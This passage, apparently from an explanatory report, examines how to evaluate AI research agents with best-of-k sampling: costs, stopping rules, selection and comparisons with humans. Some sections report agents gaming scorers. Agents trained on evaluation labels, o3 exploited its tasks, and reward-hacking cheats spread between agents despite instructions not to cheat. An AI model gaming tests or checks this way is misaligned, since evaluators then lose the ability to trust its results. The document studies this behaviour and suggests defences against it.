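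Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. It fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the curve with the higher mean as the sound group, and stops once the number of attempts passes the estimated turnover point. With the same grading model, the rule used 28 percent fewer samples at the largest sample budget and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. In cases where extra attempts lowered accuracy, the rule raised final accuracy from 5 percent to 9 percent.

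The rule needs at least 32 attempts, which is more than many evaluators of research agents can afford to run. The experiments also covered only problems with a definite right answer.

### Research agents that exploit the scorer

In research tasks, the highest-scoring attempt can be flawed even when flawed attempts are rare. Ten of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 312 main runs broke the data rules. Five trained on the labeled evaluation file and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

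If all 312 runs are treated as one pool, the chance of getting at least one of those seven is 2 percent with one attempt, 20 percent with ten and 90 percent with 100. An evaluator who picked by score alone would therefore usually select a valid program from ten attempts but an invalid one from 100.

The effect of including attempts that broke the rules is easy to miss at small k. Including them raised the median best-of-ten result only from 0.7548 to 0.7565. It would distort a forecast from the upper tail much more, because the highest score would lie about eight standard deviations above the average instead of fewer than three, making the tail look heavy.

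The curve can fall if invalid results count as 0. In the five-run pool, suppose the run that scored 9 is invalid but the selector still ranks it first. The expected value of the selected run is then 3.6 for one attempt, 3.5 for two, 2.6 for three, 1.4 for four and 0 for five.

A score can be accurate even when the run broke a rule. None of the ten runs saw the hidden flights, and the runs that trained on the evaluation file had extra data from the right year. Those runs also stayed well ahead on the following year's flights. Whether such a program is acceptable depends on why the rule exists.

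Other studies have found more exploitation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite METR, which found exploitation in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks. Had those attempts counted as valid, o3 would have scored well above experts. They also cite *DeltaML-Bench*, where the rate reached 47.9 percent for one family of agents. In a third study they describe, a simulated user kept pressing agents to raise a public score. Stronger models exploited the score more often, but explicitly telling agents not to use the public labels mostly stopped the exploitation.

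Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise rejecting invalid runs before ranking the rest. Checking runs from the top of the ranking down and stopping at the first valid one picks the same winner with less reading. A simple automatic screen may not be enough. One that flagged runs whose evaluation score exceeded their hidden score by more than 0.03 would have rejected two valid runs and missed two that trained on the evaluation labels.

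Prevention works better when possible. An evaluator can keep the labels behind a scoring service so no program can train on them. The evaluator can also catch programs that use the whole batch by checking whether the prediction for one row changes when the other rows are changed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share their work, an exploit that one of them finds can spread to all the others, which can't happen when their attempts are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit that test, and could report the fault instead.

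Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. When team members were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

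Cheats spread even after they were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no label showed acceptance, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one.

A warning from an honest teammate helped most before a cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat without that label, but 82 percent copied one with it. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

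The cheating rates depend strongly on the model and the setting. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task had a test that honest code could not pass, so cheating was the only way to get work accepted. In ordinary research tasks, honest work can also raise the score.

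The scores shown on Wang and colleagues' team forum may act much like acceptance labels. If one agent in 100 discovers an exploit, 100 separate agents would produce about one invalid run. In ten teams of ten, the same discovery could spread through one whole team and invalidate a tenth of all attempts. Anyone comparing teams with separate agents should therefore report invalid results for both.

### Checks that let wrong answers through

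For tasks graded pass or fail, false positives are the main problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied generating programs until one passes a test. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability a, and wrong but still passes with probability b. The first program to pass is then correct with probability a/(a + b). More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but they don't make the passing program more likely to be correct.

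Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on two sets of short programming problems. They checked solutions with the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. Weaker models more often produced false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts.

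False positives also become more common as k grows, because the easy problems pass early and the hard ones remain. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a = 50 percent and b = 1 percent, and half are hard, with a = 1 percent and b = 2 percent. A correct program scores 1 and a wrong one that passes scores −4. The best limit is three attempts, which gives an average score of 0.30 per problem. A limit of 100 gives −0.66, even if computing is free. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, with the same ratio of penalty to reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested.

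The argument is correct, but the limit comes from the check, not from repeated attempts. On the hard problems in this example, only a third of the programs that pass the check are correct. A second check that catches nine in ten of the wrong ones would raise that share to 83 percent. The measurements also come from 2024 models and from tests with known gaps.

Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, which never accept an invalid proof. If a checker wrongly rejects a valid proof or runs out of time, the only consequence is that more attempts are needed. For machine-checked proofs, the ordinary pass@k curve therefore holds at any k, as long as the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Somebody has to check that statement, but only once per problem.

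Exact tests of speed or numerical accuracy also avoid much of the problem, because they measure the result directly instead of judging how good it looks. But they are only as reliable as the program that runs them, as the exploit in Wang and colleagues' kernel grader shows.

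## Counting the cost of attempts and of selection

The best-of-k curve shows how much extra attempts improve the best result, but the right number of attempts also depends on the cost of running the agent and of deciding which result to keep. Another run may be cheap, while that decision can take days of an expert's time.

### The cost formula

The total cost of making k attempts and choosing a winner is

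F + k(t + e + s) + n·r + m·h.

- F is the fixed cost of setting up the task, including the grader, the agent's software and trial runs.
- t, e and s are the costs per attempt of tokens, of computing for the agent's experiments, and of automatic scoring.
- n is the number of finalists that get a second score, at a price of r each.
- m is the number of results that a person reviews, at a price of h each.

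The evaluator incurs F once, and the second term always grows with k. The last two terms need not grow with k, because the evaluator can keep n and m fixed.

The cost per attempt is an average over runs that can differ widely. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave each agent $3,000 of model credits and six days to write a research paper. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent less than half of the money, while one running on GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of it in just over two days. People had to step in during the Claude runs to patch the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. Such supervision also grows with k and is easy to leave out of a budget.

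### Reviewing every result or only the top five

Suppose an attempt costs $20 and an expert review costs $500. These prices, like those in the worked examples below, are hypothetical. The table excludes the cost of setup and second scores.

| Attempts (k) | Every result reviewed | Top five reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| 20 | $10,400 | $2,900 |
| 100 | $52,000 | $4,500 |
| 1,000 | $520,000 | $22,500 |

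When an expert reviews every attempt, review makes up 96 percent of the cost at any k, so cheaper models barely reduce the total. If the price of an attempt fell from $20 to $2, the total cost for 100 attempts would drop by 3 percent, to $50,200. If the expert reviewed only five of the 100, the same price cut would lower the total by 40 percent, to $2,700.

The cost of review also changes how many attempts are worth making. An evaluator should keep adding attempts as long as the expected improvement in the best score is worth more than the next attempt costs. Suppose scores are normally distributed, one standard deviation is worth $10,000 to the user, and the automatic score is reliable. The tenth attempt then adds $537 and the eleventh adds $477. If each attempt costs $520 including its review, the best number of attempts is ten. If each costs $20, it is about 170.

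The gain over an average attempt, minus all costs, is about $10,200 in the first case and $21,000 in the second. The five reviews cost $2,500 whether there are 50 attempts or 500, so they affect whether the project is worth doing but not the best k.

With an exponential tail, the k-th attempt adds s/k to the expected best result, where s is now the scale of the tail. If s is worth $10,000, the best k is 10,000 divided by the cost of an attempt in dollars, which gives 19 attempts at $520 each or 500 at $20 each. The heavier the tail, the more an evaluator gains by avoiding expert costs that grow with the number of attempts.

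### Screening in stages

To limit expert reviews, an evaluator can run the cheapest checks on every attempt and save the expensive ones for the few that pass. Suppose 200 attempts cost $20 each. The evaluator might use the automatic score to pick 20 finalists, rank those on fresh data at $10 each, and have an expert read the best five at $500 each. The attempts and selection would cost $6,700 in total, compared with $104,000 if the expert read all 200.

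Even a poor automatic screen can improve the best result a fixed budget buys. A budget of $10,000 buys 19 attempts if an expert reads every one, or 375 if an automatic score picks five for the expert to read. Suppose quality and screening errors are both normally distributed and the expert always recognizes the best of the results they read. Reading all 19 then gives a winner that is on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. If the automatic score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the screened winner is on average about 2.3 above. The two plans give equally good winners at a correlation of just under 0.3.

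This calculation fails if the top of the ranking is full of invalid results. In the flight-delay study, the seven highest scores among 312 runs came from programs that broke the data rules, so an expert who read only the top five would have found nothing usable. The evaluator therefore has to reject invalid runs before applying the cap.

### Stopping when a result is good enough

If attempts run one after another, the evaluator doesn't have to choose k in advance. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when to stop in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Let X be the score of a new attempt and c its cost, in score units. The evaluator finds the score z at which the expected improvement from one more attempt equals its cost:

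E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The search continues until the best score exceeds z, the score at which another attempt is worth exactly what it costs. This threshold stays the same throughout the search because every attempt comes from the same distribution and the evaluator can always go back to an earlier result.

For standard normal scores, the left-hand side is φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)), where φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the chance of a score below z. With a cost of 0.01 per attempt, z is about 1.94. About 2.6 percent of attempts score above z, so the search takes 38 attempts on average. The final score averages 2.32, and subtracting 0.38 for the attempts leaves 1.94. Under this rule, the expected score minus the expected cost of the search always equals z.

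Someone who runs all the attempts at once has to choose the number beforehand. At the same cost per attempt, the best number is 40, which gives an average best score of 2.16, or 1.76 after costs. They can't save money by stopping when an early attempt does well, or run more when all 40 do badly, but they finish much sooner. The table assumes that each attempt takes twelve hours. It also includes a compromise, in which the evaluator runs batches of ten and decides after each batch whether to stop.

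| Plan | Average attempts | Average best score | After costs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 38 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 19 days |
| Batches of ten | 41 | 2.32 | 1.91 | 2 days |
| All at once | 40 | 2.16 | 1.76 | 12 hours |

Running attempts in batches of ten takes about a tenth as long as running them one at a time and keeps most of the benefit of stopping early. The stopping rule is the same, except that X is the best of the ten results and c is 0.10, which lowers z to 1.91.

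Some searches also take much longer than the average. One in ten needs more than 86 attempts, which would take over six weeks if run one at a time. If waiting for an attempt costs as much as running it, c doubles to 0.02 and z falls to 1.66, which makes running all the attempts at once the better plan.

Weitzman's rule also applies to choosing between agents. Each agent has its own z, and the evaluator starts with the highest. At the same cost, an agent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a z of 1.94, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a z of 1.33, so the evaluator starts with the first agent despite its lower mean.

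A weakness of the rule is that z depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, which the evaluator usually has to estimate. If scores had an unnoticed ceiling at 1.9, a search with z at 1.94 would never end, so the search also needs a maximum number of attempts. The simple rule also doesn't account for what the evaluator learns from earlier scores. A surprisingly high score may be a reason to continue, because it suggests that the tail is heavier than the evaluator thought.

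### Failure likelihood per dollar

On pass-or-fail tasks, an evaluator may have to choose between a cheap agent that rarely succeeds and an expensive one that often does. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a single number for this choice. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the number is

−ln(1 − p)/c,

the negative log failure likelihood per dollar. Higher is better, and the derivation is short.

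1. If agent i makes k_i attempts, the chance that every attempt by every agent fails is the product of the terms (1 − p_i)^k_i.
2. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each attempt by agent i contributes −ln(1 − p_i).
3. A dollar spent on agent i therefore contributes −ln(1 − p_i)/c_i, whatever else the evaluator has bought.
4. The best plan spends the whole budget on the agent with the highest number.

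Here are two hypothetical agents with a budget of $1,000.

| | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Cost per attempt | $20 | $250 |
| −ln(1 − p)/c, per $1,000 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Cost per success, c/p | $200 | $278 |
| Chance that all attempts fail | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Dong and Shigida compare their measure with c/p, which other researchers call the cost of pass. The two nearly agree when p is small, because −ln(1 − p) is then close to p, but in this example they rank the two agents differently. The cheap agent is better on c/p, so it costs less on average for someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, with no spending limit. The expensive agent is better on Dong and Shigida's measure, so it gives someone with a fixed $1,000 a higher chance of success.

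The measure holds for a single task if attempts are independent, each has the same chance of success and the same cost, and a reliable check recognizes a success. The budget must also be large compared with the price of an attempt, because nobody can buy a fraction of one. With $400, the best plan is one expensive attempt and seven cheap ones. The chance that all eight fail is 5 percent, compared with 12 percent for twenty cheap attempts.

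Dong and Shigida note that mixing agents can also be best when the budget covers many tasks, because one agent may solve what another can't. A benchmark's average success rate is therefore the wrong p to use, since it doesn't show which tasks an agent can never solve.

For graded scores, the evaluator must first choose a target, and that choice can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a $20 agent has normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, a $200 agent has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For a target of 2, the $20 agent is ahead, at 1.15 per $1,000 against 0.86. For a target of 3, the $200 agent is ahead, at 0.12 against 0.07.

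Using 216 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and a budget of up to $2 per problem, Dong and Shigida compared repeated single answers from a model with one long run by an agent that could test and revise its code, and with three agent runs that shared the budget. Repeated single answers solved the most problems at every budget and with every model. On one easy problem, a single answer was right just under 30 percent of the time, so an agent run costing ten times as much would have needed a 97 percent success rate to match ten single answers.

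The agents also solved fewer problems per call to the model, so the price of their calls doesn't explain the gap. Dong and Shigida attribute the gap to agents spending much of their budget on unproductive revisions.

An evaluator can also use the same measure, −ln(1 − p)/c, to choose how long each run should be. Each further call in a run tends to cost more because the agent's record keeps growing. On the easy problem, the cost of a run rose almost with the square of the number of calls. The evaluator finds the number of calls at which the measure is highest, stops each run there, and starts a new one.

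The result applies to short, self-contained puzzles, one agent program and older models such as OpenAI's o3. On software and command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budgets.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

When results take little effort to produce, checking them can become most of the work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts solve or advance 372 of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI apparently spread its attempts over many problems instead of making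 many attempts at each.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. This covers only the problems on which the model made progress. If each of the other problems cost as much, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems with progress. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, so each full solution would cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

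An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, raised the same question. Willison (2026) interpreted the token cost as under $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI's wording, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, seems to mean $2,000 for all ten. Either way, the figure excludes the time of the people who turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help.

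Machine-checked proofs remove most of the work of review. About 45 percent of the October papers came with some code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The checking takes very little computing time. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, reports that one checker checks all of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

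A person still has to check the formal statement, but this is much quicker than reading the proof. One of the October papers, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, and its formal statement is nine lines. Even so, Xena noted in mid-November that nobody had yet systematically checked the release with its recommended tests for AI-written Lean code.

The other 55 percent, or about 400 papers, need a full human review. That would cost about $200,000 at the earlier price of $500 each, and $500 wouldn't buy a careful reading of a long proof. If reading a formal statement costs $50, reviewing the roughly 325 papers with Lean code would cost only about $16,000. OpenAI paid for the attempts, but other mathematicians bear much of the cost of checking them.

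The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs. These 17 papers are 2.4 percent of the manuscripts, which is best read as a minimum because people had had only four days to look for errors.

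The sign error also suggests that papers others rely on should be checked first, because one review then protects several results. For example, one proof in the release, that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new papers.

### When only an expert can judge the result

Many research results have no formal proof and no reliable score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

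Each review took days, so the study covered only two papers. The tokens for each paper cost less than $1,500. If a review takes three days and an expert's day costs $800, the review costs $2,400. Ten attempts at one question would then take 30 days to review, and spending more money would do little to shorten this, because few people know an unpublished question well enough to grade the answers.

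Kirgis and colleagues themselves screened out the papers from two pilot runs, which they considered too weak to send to the experts. Both runs used the same model without its extended reasoning.

AI reviewers could make such screening routine. A review from the strongest tool in the study cost $60. The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the experts and never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. But it was milder than the experts, usually giving a "weak reject", and another tool recommended accepting early drafts.

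Lenient scoring doesn't hurt screening as long as better papers still get higher scores. Two rejected papers aren't enough to tell whether they do. An evaluator can find out by having the experts also read a few randomly chosen papers that the screen rejected. Adding two of these to the top five would cost another $1,000 at the earlier price. If the experts like one of them as much as the top five, the screen is probably discarding good work, and spending more on review would help more than extra attempts.

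## Comparing agents with humans given the same time

A best-of-k score is easier to interpret if human researchers have worked on the same task. Evaluators often give humans and agents the same time, but this can mean the same elapsed time or the same total working time. A thousand agents running in parallel for eight hours do 8,000 hours of work, compared with eight for one person.

### Five things an evaluator can hold equal

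An evaluator can give agents and humans the same wall-clock time, total working hours, number of attempts, money, or computing for experiments. These comparisons measure different things, and their results can conflict.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for agents and 1.5 for people. A person's attempt takes eight hours and eight GPU-hours of experiments (one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor). An agent's attempt takes two hours and four GPU-hours. The person earns $100 an hour, the agent uses $20 of tokens per attempt, and a GPU-hour costs $3, so an attempt costs $824 for the person and $32 for the agent.

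For each basis of comparison, the table shows how many agent attempts match one person's attempt, and the expected score of the best of those attempts if they are independent and selection is perfect. The person's expected score is always 1.5.

| Held equal | Question | Agent attempts | Best agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Is one agent's attempt as good as one person's? | 1 | 0 |
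| Computing for experiments | Who makes better use of scarce processors? | 2 | 0.56 |
| Total working hours | Who achieves more per hour of work? | 4 | 1.03 |
| Money | Which is the better buy? | 25 | 1.97 |
| Wall-clock time, with 100 agents | Who has the better result by a deadline? | 400 | 2.97 |

The person does better on the first three bases of comparison and the agents do better on the other two, even though neither side's abilities change.

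The result of a comparison by wall-clock time depends on how many agents the evaluator runs, because a deadline doesn't limit their number. Ten agents would reach 2.16 in the same eight hours, and 1,000 would reach 3.62.

For someone choosing between hiring people and using agents, total cost is usually the best basis for comparison, as long as it includes the cost of checking the results. Becker also prefers total economic cost for questions about economic decisions or automated AI research, and expects agents to look much better by that measure. A laboratory whose GPUs are always busy should compare results per GPU-hour instead.

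### What 88 hours meant for Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have done about 880,000 hours of work. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 440 years to work that many hours.

The true total is lower because many agents started late, after OpenAI moved them to Navier–Stokes from other problems. It moved them after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is only about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months of continuous work.

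Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Willison gets the same figure by applying the public price of GPT-6 Astra to 300 billion output tokens, but those tokens cover all the problems OpenAI tried. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. If a mathematician costs $150,000 a year, $6.5 million pays for 43 years of work.

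No mathematician could have competed with the agents under an 88-hour deadline. A more informative comparison is with the 43 mathematicians whom the same money could employ for a year. It still favors the agents, because mathematicians had surely spent far more than 43 person-years on the problem since the 1930s.

These totals leave out the human work the agents relied on. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave the agents the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups. Live Science credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the general approach, which adds a smooth outside force to the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster had spent months on the same strategy and had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. He has asked whether the model had access to them. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw this work before its release, but cannot rule out that de-identified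 usage data helped improve its models.

### Humans need a best-of-k curve too

Comparing the best of many agents with one person, or the average agent with the best of several people, is misleading. In the example above, the best of ten agents scores 1.54 on average, about the same as one person (1.5). But the best of three people scores 2.35 on average (1.5 + 0.85), and matching that takes about 65 agents.

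| People | Best person's score | Agents needed | Cost of the people | Cost of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 10 | $824 | $320 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 65 | $2,472 | $2,080 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 500 | $8,240 | $16,000 |

Agents cost much less than one person, slightly less than three, about the same as four, and about twice as much as ten. People have a higher average score, so adding a few more of them is enough to reach scores that agents reach only very rarely.

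These numbers depend on the spread of human scores. Matching the best of three people would take about 22 agents if the standard deviation for people were 0.5 instead of 1, and about 215 if it were 1.5.

A handful of experts can't show which case is right. Even if the spread is known to be 1, the average score of three people has a standard error of 0.58. An error of that size would change the estimated number of agents needed to match one person from ten to either four or 33. The best score among three people is even less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so one study might find a best score that 11 agents could match and another might find one that would take about 620.

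People are also harder to sample than agents. An agent can repeat a task with no memory of earlier attempts, but a person remembers what they learned from the first, so an evaluator needs a new person for each attempt. The human curve therefore includes differences in skill and depends on whom the evaluator recruits. Experts in the exact subject would have a different curve from general machine-learning engineers.

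### Unequal hours and unequal attempts

Becker argues that many benchmarks understate what agents can do because they don't let agents do enough work. Becker thinks an agent should be allowed to continue until its results stop improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would.

One of Becker's examples is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark that asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met. Agents had up to 12 hours. Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. On the three papers where the human work continued for 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent, compared with 26.6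 percent for OpenAI's o1.

Becker describes this as humans scoring about twice as high as the best agent in four times the time. The factor of two seems to come from comparing the human result on three papers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0 percent on all 20. On the same three papers, the human score was about 1.6 times o1's.

More time would have helped o1 very little. With software that kept it from stopping early, it scored 24.4 percent on the full benchmark in 12 hours and 26.0 percent in 36 hours. Most of its progress came in the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 only after 24 hours. An evaluator who stopped both at 12 hours would have concluded o1 was better. Becker accepts that the unequal limits were reasonable for the models of the time, but expects models from April 2026 to make better use of a longer run.

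The number of attempts was unequal too, because the human score is a best of three and o1's is an average of three. The standard errors that Starace and colleagues report suggest that o1's scores on a single paper typically varied by about 2 to 5 points between runs. Taking o1's best of three would then add about 2 to 5 points, at most a third of the 15-point gap. This estimate is rough because there were only three runs per paper.

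Even the 48 human hours are hard to interpret. People worked part-time for up to four weeks, and the total includes hours when experiments ran unattended. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Only the leading attempt on each paper continued after the first week, so slow starters could not catch up, and the result may be a little lower than a true best of three after 48 hours.

Newer results show that extra spending helps only if the agent uses it well. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 hours per paper. With the model GLM-5, a basic agent scored 22.6 percent and cost $4.90 per paper. A version designed to keep working scored 22.4 percent and cost $54.90. Chen and colleagues' own system, in which specialized agents keep their plans, code and results in shared files, scored 33.7 percent and cost $12.20.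 These scores aren't directly comparable with the human score of 41.4 percent because a different model did the grading.

Much higher PaperBench scores come from an easier version of the test, which grades only the code and doesn't check whether it runs or reproduces the paper's results. In August 2026, Qwen reported scores on this version of 93.0 percent for its Qwen3.8-Max model, 90.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4 percent on it.

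With equal money, agents could make many more attempts. If a person costs $100 an hour, 48 hours cost $4,800, which would pay for 12 attempts by o1 at Starace and colleagues' estimate of $400 each, or about 390 at $12.20. But someone also has to find the best attempt. If each attempt is graded automatically at Starace and colleagues' price of $66, $4,800 would pay for only about 60 of the $12.20 attempts.

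### Agents that stop early

Agents and humans given the same time limit may not work equally long. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 processor to train a small language model for a particular test. Each task paired one of four models with one of seven tests. Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent before this training and 51.1 percent for the versions that their developers had trained and released. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9 percent for the best agent.

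Many agents left most of their ten hours unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours. On its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after an average of 53 minutes and scored 13.8 percent. On its high setting, it worked for 99 minutes and scored 17.8 percent.

Becker thinks such agents could probably have done better, and notes that longer runs tended to score higher. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because stronger models may work longer. Rank and colleagues also tested different time limits, which is more direct evidence. Agents reached 10 to 12 percent within an hour. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five.

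A longer time limit doesn't help an agent that stops early by itself. Rank and colleagues abandoned an experiment with a 20-hour limit because agents often stopped well before ten hours. An evaluator can tell the agent to continue, or use the remaining time for new attempts. For example, six attempts of 99 minutes fit into ten hours on one processor, and the evaluator could keep the one that does best on separate validation questions.

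The comparison with the developers' models does not hold time or computing equal. Rank and colleagues note that expert teams use thousands of GPU-hours to train such models. At ten hours per attempt, 1,000 GPU-hours is enough for 100 agent attempts.

The agents also have an advantage because each has to improve only one test score, while developers want a model that is useful for many purposes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent at calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. This is one of three such results that Rank and colleagues highlight from hundreds of runs, so it compares the best of many agent attempts with one official release.

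### What the same money buys

WeirdML consists of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as recognizing a shape from scattered points. In the standard version, a model submits up to five programs, receives the test accuracy of each after submitting it, and is scored on its best. The benchmark's creator wrote in a comment on *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark* that a run of an early version typically took 5 to 15 minutes.

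Becker notes that a run costs a few dollars at most, while a person would probably need a few hours of work worth hundreds of dollars. Becker expects recent models to do much better, and possibly reach the top of the scale, if spending on them were comparable to the cost of a person's time.

Results from a newer version of WeirdML partly confirm this. This version lets the model explore the training data, run its own experiments and use up to 20 million tokens before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 76.4 to 87.9 percent as its cost per run rose from $1.80 to $9.00. GPT-5.5 improved from 84.9 to 88.3 percent as its cost rose from $2.60 to $5.30. The best scores any model has achieved on each task average 92.3 percent, so Opus closed about 70 percent of its gap to that level and GPT-5.5 closed nearly half.

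Besides the change in budget, the models gained new tools. On four or five tasks each, they also trained a model beforehand and included it in the submitted program, which avoided the usual two-minute limit on training. The rules allowed this, and it rarely produced a record score. Most of the improvement came from doing well more consistently, not from setting new records on individual tasks.

Even the larger budget is far less than a person would probably cost. At $100 an hour, three hours of human work would cost $300, which would pay for 33 of the new Opus runs or 57 of the GPT-5.5 runs.

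The accuracy of these numbers depends on the estimate of human time, and nobody has timed people on the tasks. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's creator asked four language models to predict how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI assistance. Their predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own guesses for three tasks were three to eight times lower than the models' predictions. If the estimate of human time is wrong by some factor, the number of agent attempts in an equal-money comparison is wrong by the same factor.

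### When equal time favors the agents

An equal-time comparison can make agents that stop early or cost very little look worse than they should. It can also make agents look too good, for example when experiments need scarce hardware. Suppose a laboratory has eight processors and wants to make 100 ten-hour attempts that need one processor each. Running them all takes 13 batches, or 130 hours. In ten hours, the laboratory can make only eight attempts, and the best of these is expected to be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

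Cheaper tokens would not remove this limit. In PostTrainBench, an attempt used up to $30 of processor time. Tokens for GPT-5.2 cost less than $35 per run. A run apparently covered all 28 tasks, which works out to about $1.25 per task. If those figures are typical, processor time makes up about 96 percent of the cost of a full ten-hour attempt.

A short time limit can also leave people too little time to learn the task. Suppose a person needs ten hours to understand a paper and its code before making any progress. That leaves only 17 percent of a 12-hour test for making progress, compared with 79 percent of a 48-hour test. A researcher who works on the same subject for years needs to do this learning only once, so the short test understates what they could do. Starace and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning people to the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

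Agents also benefit when a task gives them an immediate score. Agents can usually see their score as they work on METR's RE-Bench, so Becker points out that a simple program could run many short attempts in a row and keep the best. Chen and colleagues' system worked this way on an insult-detection task. In 23 hours it ran 74 rounds of experiments and improved its best validation result 18 times, raising a measure of accuracy from 0.903 to 0.982.

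Most research has no instant score, and a scientist may need weeks to find out whether an idea works. A large agent advantage on a task with instant feedback could therefore shrink or disappear in ordinary research. To test this, an evaluator could hide the score from both agents and humans until the end and let each choose which result to submit.

### What a fair report would show

A fair report would plot the best score separately against wall-clock time, money and the number of attempts, with curves for agents and people on each plot. If GPUs are scarce, it should also plot the score against GPU-hours.

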